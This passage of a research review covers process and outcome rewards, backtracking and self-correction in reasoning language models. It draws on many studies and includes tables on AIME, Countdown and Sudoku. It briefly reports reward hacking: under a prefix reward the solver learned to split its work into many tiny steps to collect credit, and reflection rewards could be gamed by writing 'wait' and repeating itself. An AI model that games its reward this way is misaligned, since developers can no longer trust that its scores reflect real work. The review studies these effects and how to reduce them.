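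The prefix reward beat outcome rewards on first-attempt accuracy for all three models tested. Averaged over eight sets of problems, it scored 35.4% against 33.7%, 38.0% against 36.6%, and 44.8% against 42.9%. The next table gives pass@k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and includes a third method, which mixes the PRM's average score for all steps into the final reward.

| Model | Reward | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@128 |
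|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Outcome | 15.4 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
| | Average step score | 12.4 | 25.7 | 30.2 | 46.5 |
| | Sound prefix | 17.4 | 32.3 | 36.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Outcome | 19.1 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| | Average step score | 16.0 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 53.6 |
| | Sound prefix | 20.5 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Outcome | 28.1 | 48.2 | 54.2 | 68.1 |
| | Average step score | 20.3 | 37.8 | 45.7 | 65.3 |
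| | Sound prefix | 29.5 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 70.6 |

The prefix reward's lead at 128 attempts fits the diversity argument, and it is largest for the 8-billion-parameter model. With Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, the prefix reward falls slightly behind at 8 and 16 attempts. The two exams have only 60 problems in total, so each problem is worth 1.7 points and the smaller differences mean little. Rewarding the average step score does worse than the outcome reward in most of the table. The two rewards are both built on step scores but had opposite effects, which counts against any general conclusion about step rewards.

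The prefix reward led to its own form of reward hacking. The solver numbered its steps and earned credit for those before the first error, so it learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which put more of the text before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of each correct prefix.

The method helps self-correction less than it helps diversity. If a trace contains a mistake and a repair and ends in the right answer, all of it earns full credit. But if the trace later fails for another reason, the method lowers the probability of everything after the first mistake, including the good repair.

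### Rewards for revision itself

Other researchers reward revision directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, reward the quality of a model's reflection, because a model could earn a reward for merely reflecting by writing "wait" and repeating itself.

Their training has two stages. The model first solves problems and writes critiques of its own solutions. The researchers keep the critiques that reach the right verdict and answer, and train the model to produce more like them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning combines an outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10, which a strong language model such as GPT-4o gives after reading the whole trace. The judge looks for places where the model checks or corrects itself and applies five criteria:

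- **Truthfulness:** the reflection is right about whether the earlier step was correct.
- **Constructiveness:** it offers a valid correction or a specific next step.
- **Specificity:** it locates the error.
- **Substantiveness:** it does real checking, such as deriving a formula again.
- **Information gain:** it breaks a loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

The reward puts truthfulness first, so a reflection that finds fault with a correct step or approves a wrong one scores at most 2, however thorough it looks. A reflection that finds and fixes an error scores 6 to 8. The highest scores go to reflections that check the work by a different method or offer an insight that simplifies the problem. A model can therefore earn credit for backtracking, which scoring each step for correctness doesn't guarantee.

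A 7-billion-parameter model's score on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the first stage and 65.1% after the second. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the outcome alone, the reflection score alone, and both together. On the 2024 AIME, its score leveled off at about 42% to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both.

The most relevant test had the 7-billion-parameter model correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Seven of those answers were right. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model fixed one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After the first stage of training it fixed four and made one wrong, and after the second it fixed nine and made one wrong, which raised the total to 15 right answers. The sample is small, and correcting another model's finished answer differs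 from a model catching its own mistake midway, but this test comes closer to measuring a recovery rate than counting reflective phrases does.

Wang and colleagues' measure of effective reflection is weaker. It is the share of reflective phrases that appear in correct answers, so it rises with accuracy even if reflection hasn't changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, the share rose from 0.26 to 0.50 while accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.1%. Those figures imply that the average wrong answer contained about 3.6 times as many reflective phrases as the average right one before training, and about 1.7 times as many afterward. The model may have learned to waste less reflection on failing attempts, but the numbers don't show that any particular reflection helped.

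A judge's opinion is also open to reward hacking, and some methods replace it with a check. *REIN* (2026) has the model judge whether its draft answer is correct, and rewards it if that judgment is right. This tests the model's honesty about the draft but doesn't locate the error. For creative writing, which has no answer key, *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a reflective step only if it makes a reference text more likely. This progress score applies only to reflection. It depends on how many reflections helped, not on how much they helped, and each extra one adds less, so the model has little reason to pad its trace with them.

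Training can also target what happens after a mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to prefer a continuation that corrects a wrong step over one that builds on it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) teaches a model to issue an explicit command to backtrack. The software then deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note on why it failed. Deleting the branch is a sensible precaution because abandoned branches can continue to mislead a model.

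### How backtracking protects against a bad grader

All of these methods depend on graders that make mistakes, and small mistakes can add up over a long trace. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem at answer time, when a grader steers a model that is no longer being trained.

In the simplest example, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and any string without c is acceptable. A fair method would choose a and b equally often. Suppose the grader overrates any partial string that ends in a by 10%. A program that picks each letter in proportion to the grader's scores and never goes back will choose a 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to notice in a single letter, but over 10,000 letters the program will write about 5,238 a's, while a fair method would write 5,000, give or take about 50. Grader errors of at most 10% are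 therefore enough to move the output far from the target.

Their remedy is to have the program choose at random, at each point, between adding a step and erasing its last one. The grader's score for a partial answer affects both the chance of moving to it and the chance of backing out of it later. If the grader overrates a partial answer, the program is more likely to enter it and, in the same proportion, more likely to leave it, so the error cancels out.

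Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method produces final answers in the correct proportions, to any desired accuracy, if the grader's estimates stay within a fixed factor of the truth and final answers can be checked exactly. The computation required grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square in a refined version. They also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the exact check and applies to graders that are accurate only on average.

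Another of their examples shows why going back is useful in itself. The grader is one step late, so its score reflects everything except the step just taken. The score can't help a program choose its next step, but it can reveal that the previous one was bad. Only a program that can backtrack benefits from this information. Mathematicians are in a similar position, since they often notice that an approach is flawed only a few lines later.

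The experiments are small, including balancing brackets in strings of 32 characters and writing Python test cases with a half-billion-parameter model, and the improvements mostly required extra computation. An outside program also does the backtracking, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on step rewards will learn to backtrack. The result does make the critics' charge more serious, because if training on an imperfect grader discouraged backtracking, it would remove a defense against that grader's errors.

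### Ideas the prover can't finish

Backtracking can limit the damage from a grader's moderate errors, but the grader may badly misjudge an unfamiliar idea. If the prover doesn't know how to use the idea, its success rate falls, so the step that introduced the idea looks like a mistake.

Suppose a solver and a prover each have a 30% chance of solving a geometry problem, and a routine next step leaves both chances unchanged. If the solver instead rewrites the problem in complex numbers, its chance rises to 60% but the prover's falls to 5%, so the prover's progress score is −0.25. The formula used by Setlur and colleagues multiplies this score by a weight, α, and adds it to the outcome term, which is the solver's chance of success. The routine step therefore earns 0.30 and the unusual one earns 0.60 − 0.25α. Training favors the routine step if α is above 1.2 and the unusual step if α is below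 1.2, because the solver's higher chance of success then outweighs the prover's negative score.

An outcome reward can credit an unusual step only if the solver can already finish the solution from there. If the solver can't, a prover with different strengths might succeed from that step and show that it is useful before the solver can exploit it. Whether a separate prover widens or narrows exploration therefore depends on which ideas it can finish and the solver can't. The theory of Setlur and colleagues requires that the prover and solver not disagree too much, but they are likely to disagree about original ideas.

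Their provers also stayed fixed during training, and the solver overtook them within a few updates. The gains still continued, which suggests that an outdated prover can distinguish many useful steps from useless ones. But the problems came from MATH, where most useful ideas are standard. Setlur and colleagues say that choosing good provers for a solver that keeps changing is an open problem.

Hu and colleagues use the solver's own continuations, which removes the mismatch between the solver and the model that continues its work. But the solver may still not know how to finish from a good step, and estimates from a few continuations are noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the true chance of success as a hidden quantity that finite samples can only approximate. If a step raises that chance from 30% to 40% and the grader runs eight continuations before and after,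 the measured change has a standard error of about 24 points, so a helpful step will often appear harmful. An original idea that succeeds only occasionally is especially easy to miss, because eight continuations may contain no successes.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives partial credit based on a reference solution to each task instead of using a learned estimate. This takes less compute, but a route that differs from the reference may earn little credit. A correctness score could credit the change to complex numbers even if the checker couldn't finish the problem, but it would also credit valid steps that lead to dead ends.

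Rewards can reinforce only the approaches a model tries. Qu and colleagues found that all their starting models used a fairly narrow set of strategies, and they expect progress rewards to help more when a model has a wider range of strategies.

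## The view that the starting model matters more than the reward

A reward can reinforce backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks. Supporters of the third view conclude that backtracking depends mostly on what a model learned before reinforcement learning, and much less on whether the reward covers steps or only final answers. On this view, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model already showed some of the reflection that increased during training.

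### Why Qwen improved at Countdown and Llama stalled

The main evidence comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's traces grew much longer and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only 30%.

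The researchers had another language model count how often the traces showed verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working from the target back towards the given numbers). Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before training began, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of the habits than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

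Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tried giving Llama the habits it lacked. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces displaying chosen habits, trained Llama to imitate them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. With the five sets of traces that contained backtracking, either alone or with other habits, Llama improved substantially and matched or beat Qwen. With two control sets that contained no reasoning, one with empty traces and the other with placeholder text as long as the real traces, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer traces alone were not enough.

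In another set, every trace showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did as well after imitating these as after imitating correct ones. A step grader that checks correctness would mark down at least the conclusions of these traces, even though they were good preparation. But Llama imitated them only in the preparatory stage, and the reward that followed still came from solving puzzles, so the experiment doesn't suggest that developers should reward wrong reasoning.

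In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on wrong traces before reinforcement learning. On most of eight puzzle tasks, the results followed the same pattern as with correct traces. But when they trained a model on backtracking traces shuffled so that each question came with reasoning about a different question, reinforcement learning hardly improved the model. The shuffled traces still had the same format and reversals, so a habit of backtracking seems to help only if the model has also learned to apply it to the problem it has been given.

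Claude's traces were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also looked for a more general source of the habits. Backtracking and verification were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. The researchers selected documents that contained the four habits, rewrote them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on the resulting 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of mathematics with few of the habits in it, improved only a little.

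These experiments are good evidence that a model's starting habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. But they used small models and a single game that is unusually well suited to trial and error. And because every model trained on the same reward, the experiments can't show that the starting model matters more than the reward.

### Correcting planted mistakes

If reinforcement learning amplifies a skill that models already have, models that were never trained as reasoning models should show some of that skill. Five such models were in the planted-mistake experiment by Silver and colleagues, and all five sometimes recovered. Even the weakest on GSM8K, Nemo 12B, was right in 9.3% of cases. On competition problems from MATH, the two largest reached 52.2% and 54.0%, not far behind the 61.6% of QwQ-32B Preview, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.0%, but it is several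 times larger than any of the others.

Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training amplifies traits "already meaningfully present in models". The evidence fits this conclusion, but all five models were chat models, which developers had trained further after the base stage. The planted mistakes were also fairly easy to catch, since many, like the overtime rate in Eliza's problem, contradicted a number in the question.

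Larger models seem to cope better with errors in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that planted mathematical errors lowered accuracy by an average of 18% across the models tested, but by only 3% to 7% for three larger ones. GPT-4o mini, a small model, carried the wrong value through the rest of its calculation without flagging it.

A larger experiment shows how well models recover from disruptions after reasoning training. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning or by imitating a model trained that way. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve, interrupted each trace at five points and inserted one of seven disruptions, such as a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then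 continued from each disruption eight times. In most cases it reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts, and the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row.

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's trace. When QwQ-32B took over disrupted traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97.1% of them. When the small model took over QwQ's traces, it recovered on 67.1% of them, only slightly more than the 65.3% it recovered on its own traces. Recovery depended far more on which model did the correcting than on the quality of the reasoning before the disruption.

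Expressions of doubt played some part in recovery. They normally made up about 15% of sentences and became more frequent right after a disruption. When the researchers paraphrased a trace in a more assertive style, doubt fell to about 7%, most models' traces got shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" raised recovery by about 20 percentage points after an early switch to an unrelated subject, but by less than one point after a wrong step, where most models already recovered nearly every time.

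### Learning to reject a wrong answer

Imitating backtracking prepared Llama for reinforcement learning, but two studies suggest that imitation alone doesn't teach a model to correct itself. In the more direct test, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in traces and trained a model to write the correction that should follow. The model learned to correct planted mistakes reliably, but not its own. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues varied the share of training problems whose traces turned a wrong answer into a right one, from none to all. The trained models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

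Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. They divide a trace into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to accept the latest attempt or try again. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, c the chance that the model accepts a right answer, and w the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The model's accuracy is then

accuracy = p × c / (1 − p × (1 − c) − (1 − p) × w)

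Suppose each attempt is right 20% of the time and the model always accepts a right answer. If it never rejects a wrong one, its accuracy is 20%. Accuracy rises to 33% if it rejects half of its wrong answers, and to 71% if it rejects nine in ten. These figures assume that the model can retry without limit and that every attempt has the same chance of success. The second assumption is generous, since a model often repeats its mistakes.

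The researchers tested the idea on multiplication, starting from one 7-billion-parameter model. They trained on four-digit numbers multiplied by five-digit numbers, and tested on three-digit numbers multiplied by numbers of increasing length. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems of each kind.

| Training | 3 × 4 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
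| Imitating traces with reflection | 92% | 94% | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 92% | 90% | 72% | 34% |

The two trained models perform equally well on the shorter problems but very differently on the longer ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that on the hardest problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, even though fewer than 20% of its first attempts were right. The rejection rate of the model trained by imitation fell almost to zero. It had learned to retry on familiar problems but repeated its first answer on unfamiliar ones.

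They trace the difference to how each method spreads training pressure across the trace. An outcome reward gives the whole trace one score, so it reinforces an attempt and the decision to retry equally. Imitation trains on each token separately, and since an attempt may take hundreds of tokens and a decision only a few, most of the pressure falls on the attempts. This argument has a gap, because an outcome reward also acts on hundreds of tokens in the attempt and only a few in the decision. A simpler difference may matter just as much. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on its own mistakes and loses reward whenever it accepts a wrong answer, while a model trained by imitation mostly sees another model's mistakes.

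The multiplication results count against a strong version of the starting-model view, because both trained models came from the same starting point and only one ended up with a retry habit that carried over to harder problems. But the comparison was between imitation and an outcome reward, and Zhao and colleagues leave step rewards to future work. A step reward would score the attempt and the decision whether to retry separately, so its effect on retrying would depend on how it rewarded each.

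### How outcome rewards can narrow exploration

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies approaches the starting model already uses, making some more likely must make others less likely. Outcome rewards may therefore narrow exploration too, which would weaken the case against step rewards.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on outcome rewards. In mathematics they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and gave each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model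 solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart. In another case, the trained model led by nearly 30% on single attempts but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Afterward it solves A 90% of the time and B 0.1% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from about 20% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model is almost certain to solve A both before and after training, but its chance of solving B at least once falls from 92% to 23%.

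Yue and colleagues read traces to check whether the base models' successes were lucky guesses. Among the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where lucky guesses are rare because a program has to pass a set of tests. The base model's correct traces on the hardest competition problems were often long and contained reflection, which fits the claim that reflection predates reinforcement learning.

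One objection to this comparison is that a person who can't check answers can't use a model that is right once in 256 attempts, so making a rare success common is a real gain in ability. Yue and colleagues accept that training makes models more efficient, but they make the stronger claim that it adds no new ways of reasoning. Their evidence is that the base model already assigns a reasonable probability to the trained model's traces.

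*ProRL* (2025) argues instead that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves if training continues for long enough. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to current methods and suggest longer training and better exploration as possible remedies.

A controlled experiment suggests that which side is right depends on the model's starting habits. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on Countdown, so they knew exactly what each one had seen. One model learned from the full record of a program's search, including its dead ends, while the other learned only from the solutions. The researchers then trained both with reinforcement learning on puzzles the models had already seen.

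The model that had seen only solutions became much better at single attempts, solving a little over 40% of new puzzles on the first try. It could already solve all of these before, given up to 64 tries, but now its attempts became so alike that extra ones stopped helping. The backtracking model, trained with the same kind of reward, improved at every budget. It ended up solving nearly 70% of the puzzles, compared with 57% for the search program itself, and its pattern of mistakes became less like the program's.

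The dispute was still open in 2026. In a version of their paper that cites work from April of that year, Cai and colleagues describe the mechanism as poorly understood and list two rival accounts, that reinforcement learning teaches models to search and that it exploits abilities they already have. Their own results fit a middle position. With reinforcement learning alone, a 3-billion-parameter model never learned to solve Sudoku. Its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for an answer in the right format. It could learn after imitating traces that included backtracking. Imitation supplied the new ability, and reinforcement learning made it more reliable. This agrees with the finding by Yue and colleagues that learning from a stronger model's traces can widen a model's range.

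Outcome rewards can also narrow exploration, so they are not a neutral baseline for judging step rewards. Setlur and colleagues found that a model trained on outcome rewards fell behind its starting model at 64 attempts, and that using their progress scores as step rewards reduced the gap. A step reward could therefore narrow exploration relative to the starting model but still narrow it less than an outcome reward would.

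### When backtracking improves answers

All three views assume that backtracking is worth protecting, but that depends on the problem and on what else the model could do with the same computation.

Qin and colleagues made that comparison before any reinforcement learning. They let their backtracking model write one long trace, and used the same amount of computation for many short, separate attempts by the model trained only on solutions. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The separate attempts solved more problems on Countdown, but backtracking solved more on hard Sudoku boards, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

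One reason is the depth of the search. Suppose a puzzle requires ten guesses in a row, each with a 50% chance of being right. A solver that starts again after each failure needs 1,024 attempts on average. A solver that notices each bad guess at once and takes back only that guess needs an average of 20 guesses. Countdown with four numbers takes only three operations, so a solver that starts again loses little progress.

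The Countdown experiments also showed a weakness in the training data. The backtracking model copied the search program's inefficient order of exploration and its mistakes, and making the model larger did not help. The model trained on solutions found quicker routes of its own and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. When the researchers shortened the search records so that the backtracking model had to work out one step without writing it down, it did about as well as the other model. The original version had apparently learned to write out avoidable dead ends.

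To vary the amount of backtracking, Cai and colleagues built traces in which the solver takes a wrong turn and returns a set number of times. They trained three models to imitate these traces, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. Arc-1D, the third task, asks for the rule that transforms one row of colored cells into another. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

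| Task | Model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | Qwen 3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| | Qwen 7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| | Llama 3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | Qwen 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| | Qwen 7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| | Llama 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
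| Sudoku | Qwen 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen 7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| | Llama 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

Models do best on Arc-1D with no backtracking, on Countdown with one backtrack and on Sudoku with five or ten. The Countdown result is the best supported, because it holds for all three models and for a newer one, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack and 35.2% with none. The Sudoku results are erratic. The small Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, which looks more like failed training runs than an effect of backtracking. Three tasks are also too few to establish that the best amount of backtracking rises with difficulty, especially since Arc-1D and Countdown were both hard for the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which solved 1.8% of Arc-1D problems and 0.4% of Countdown problems.

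In Countdown, the traces with one backtrack were also about seven times as long as those with none, so length could account for part of the gain. Gandhi and colleagues' results with placeholder traces make this less likely. Early evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond puzzles. On MATH problems, a half-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% after imitating solutions with one backtrack and 20.8% after imitating ordinary ones. However, a stronger model had rewritten the solutions to include the backtracks, and its rewriting may have improved them in other ways.

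The two Countdown studies reached opposite results on backtracking, but they tested it under different conditions. In Qin and colleagues' study, backtracking did worse than a rival model that was allowed many attempts, with a perfect check on each. In Cai and colleagues' study, it did better when models had one attempt and were tested after reinforcement learning. Backtracking helps more when a model has only one chance to answer and no external check to pick the right answer from several.

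### Mistakes that models fail to undo

Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models recover from almost any single disruption. But models do much worse when a whole line of argument is wrong. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the opening of a trace, up to the first "Alternatively". They compared the answer a model would give from the opening alone with the answer at the end of the full trace. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the opening pointed to a wrong answer. The drop was 43% on hard problems and 33% on easy ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

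In a second experiment, the researchers introduced the mistake themselves. They took the correct summary that a model writes at the end of its reasoning, placed it at the start of a new trace and changed only the answer, by 1 or by 10. The 7-billion-parameter model finished correctly 94.8% of the time when the summary had the right answer and 28.5% of the time when it had the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

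These numbers are far below the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues measured, and the kind of mistake probably explains much of the gap. A false line planted in sound reasoning conflicts with the lines around it, whereas a complete argument that leads smoothly to a wrong answer shows few signs of error. Models' own mistakes are often of the second kind, which suggests that experiments with single planted errors overstate how well models correct themselves.

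Liao and colleagues propose avoiding bad openings instead of repairing them. They had a model write 64 openings for each problem, used a PRM to pick the best 16 and continued only those. A majority vote over the 16 was about as accurate as one over all 64 and took less than 30% of the compute. Using step scores this way can't train backtracking away, because the model never trains on them.

Much of the reflection that models write doesn't change the answer. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked every point where a trace reached an answer. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection. In more than 90% of cases, the next answer was the same as the previous one, whether right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and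 raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The low share of corrections partly reflects how often the first answer was already right, but one of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the recovery rate. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 80.9% when they stopped it at its first answer and 84.7% when they let it continue. Further reflection therefore corrected about four of the roughly 19 problems in every hundred that it first got wrong, or one in five. That rate is modest given how much extra reasoning it took, but it is well above zero.

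Reinforcement learning did little to improve reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. The smaller model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 points. For the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This seems to conflict with the multiplication experiment, in which reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to reject wrong answers. The starting models may explain the difference, because both of Kang and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate long reasoning traces. The problems may also matter, since these models worked on familiar kinds, while the multiplication results diverged only on problems longer than any in training.

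The study also misses backtracking before the first answer, which is when most of the work on hard problems takes place. A model that abandons two approaches and solves the problem with a third would count as having got it right on the first try. So the finding supports cutting much of the checking that follows an answer, but it gives no reason to think that abandoning a failing approach midway is useless.

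### Habits that weaken during training

Later training can remove a model's habits even if they came from earlier training. In the Countdown experiments, the Llama model that had imitated all four habits used backtracking and verification more as reinforcement learning went on, but gradually stopped using subgoals and backward chaining. Llama kept either of these when it had learned only that habit and backtracking. Which habits survived depended on what else the model could do to earn the reward. Qwen, which started with all four, stopped trying them after it had imitated empty traces.

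It can also be hard to tell whether a habit is fading. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of verifying phrases would show a decline, even though the model was still testing its attempts.

Liao and colleagues report that further training may weaken a model's ability to recover from mistakes. They collected 53 hard problems, each with a faulty opening, and compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions that developers had trained further. The further-trained versions solved more problems from scratch, but their accuracy fell by 9.4 and 9.5 points when they were given the faulty opening, while the original's fell by 3.7. The difference amounts to about three questions, so it is only a hint that recovery can get worse while accuracy rises.

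None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a step reward, but they do show that a model can start with a useful habit and lose it when training favors another way of earning the reward. If a model already backtracks often, there is more backtracking for a good reward to reinforce, but also more for a reward that penalizes detours to remove.

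## How a repaired mistake is scored

Whether a step reward penalizes detours depends first on how it scores a trace in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer. Researchers use several scoring rules, which give such a trace very different scores. One common rule can rank it below a trace that never reaches an answer.

### The first-error rule

Most human step labels follow the first-error rule. An annotator looks for the first mistake in a solution, and every later step either counts as wrong or stays out of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the assumption as a formula. If z(t) is 1 when step t is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then

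if z(t) = 0, then z(t′) = 0 for every later step t′

A trace can go from right to wrong but never back.

Lightman and colleagues ended PRM800K's step labels at the first mistake partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add its location. Labeling later steps as well would have given the PRM a larger advantage. The rule also limited the annotators' work. For an annotator who can't look up the answer, judging a whole solution takes about as much work as finding its first mistake.

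The rule suited the solutions that models wrote at the time. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, point out that models writing short solutions did not habitually reflect on their work, so the steps after a mistake usually built on it. A grader only had to recognize whether a correct step led to another correct step or to a wrong one. In long traces, a model can also return from a wrong step to a correct one, and it has many chances to do so. The model that Yang and colleagues trained to write long traces averaged 7 steps and 2.5 reflective words per solution on GSM8K, but 26 steps and 12 reflective words on the 2024 AIME.

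The choice of solutions for PRM800K probably reinforced the assumption. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because these were certain to contain a mistake the PRM had failed to detect. Such data contains many mistakes that lead to a wrong answer and few that the solver repairs.

Combining step scores into one score for the whole solution can have the same effect. Lightman and colleagues multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.60. If one of the ten is a mistake that scores 0.10, the product falls to 0.06, and a later repair cannot raise it, because no probability exceeds 1. Other researchers use the lowest step score, which would leave this solution at 0.10 however good the later steps were.

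Developers still build PRMs on this rule. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train one on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, so steps after an error "inherit the error". They concede in an appendix that backtracking breaks this principle, and they propose grading only the reasoning that the model has not retracted. A program would turn the trace into a graph linking each conclusion to the claims it depends on, delete whatever the model has retracted, and estimate the chance that the rest contains an error. A repair would earn credit because it lowers that chance. They have not tested the idea, and the program would first have to work out which claims the model is retracting each time it writes "wait".

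### PRMs on self-corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing PRMs accept solutions with repaired mistakes. They built two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the model made mistakes and later corrected them. Three PRMs then classified each solution as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share they accepted, along with results from a separate test on the individual steps of 800 long solutions.

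| PRM | Flawless solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted | Share of correct steps approved | Share of approved steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 97% | 63% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 35% | 94% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 38% | 86% |

All three PRMs accepted fewer solutions when these included a repaired mistake, and MathShepherd rejected nearly three in four. The Qwen model scored much higher, at 0.88, but the last two columns suggest that this is partly because it is lenient. More than a third of the steps it approved were wrong. Its score doesn't show that it recognizes repairs, because a PRM that approved everything would score 1.00 on both sets.

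Rejecting a self-corrected solution is defensible by a strict standard, because the solution does contain a false step. But a solver trained with a process reward model (PRM) that does this would lose reward for showing a mistake and its correction, even when the final answer is right.

Yang and colleagues replace the first-error rule with two rules for the steps that follow a mistake:

- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
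- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of error.

OpenAI's o1 applied these rules, and human checkers accepted 96.3% of its judgments, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on o1's labels was more balanced than the other three. It approved 81% of correct steps, and 85% of the steps it approved were correct.

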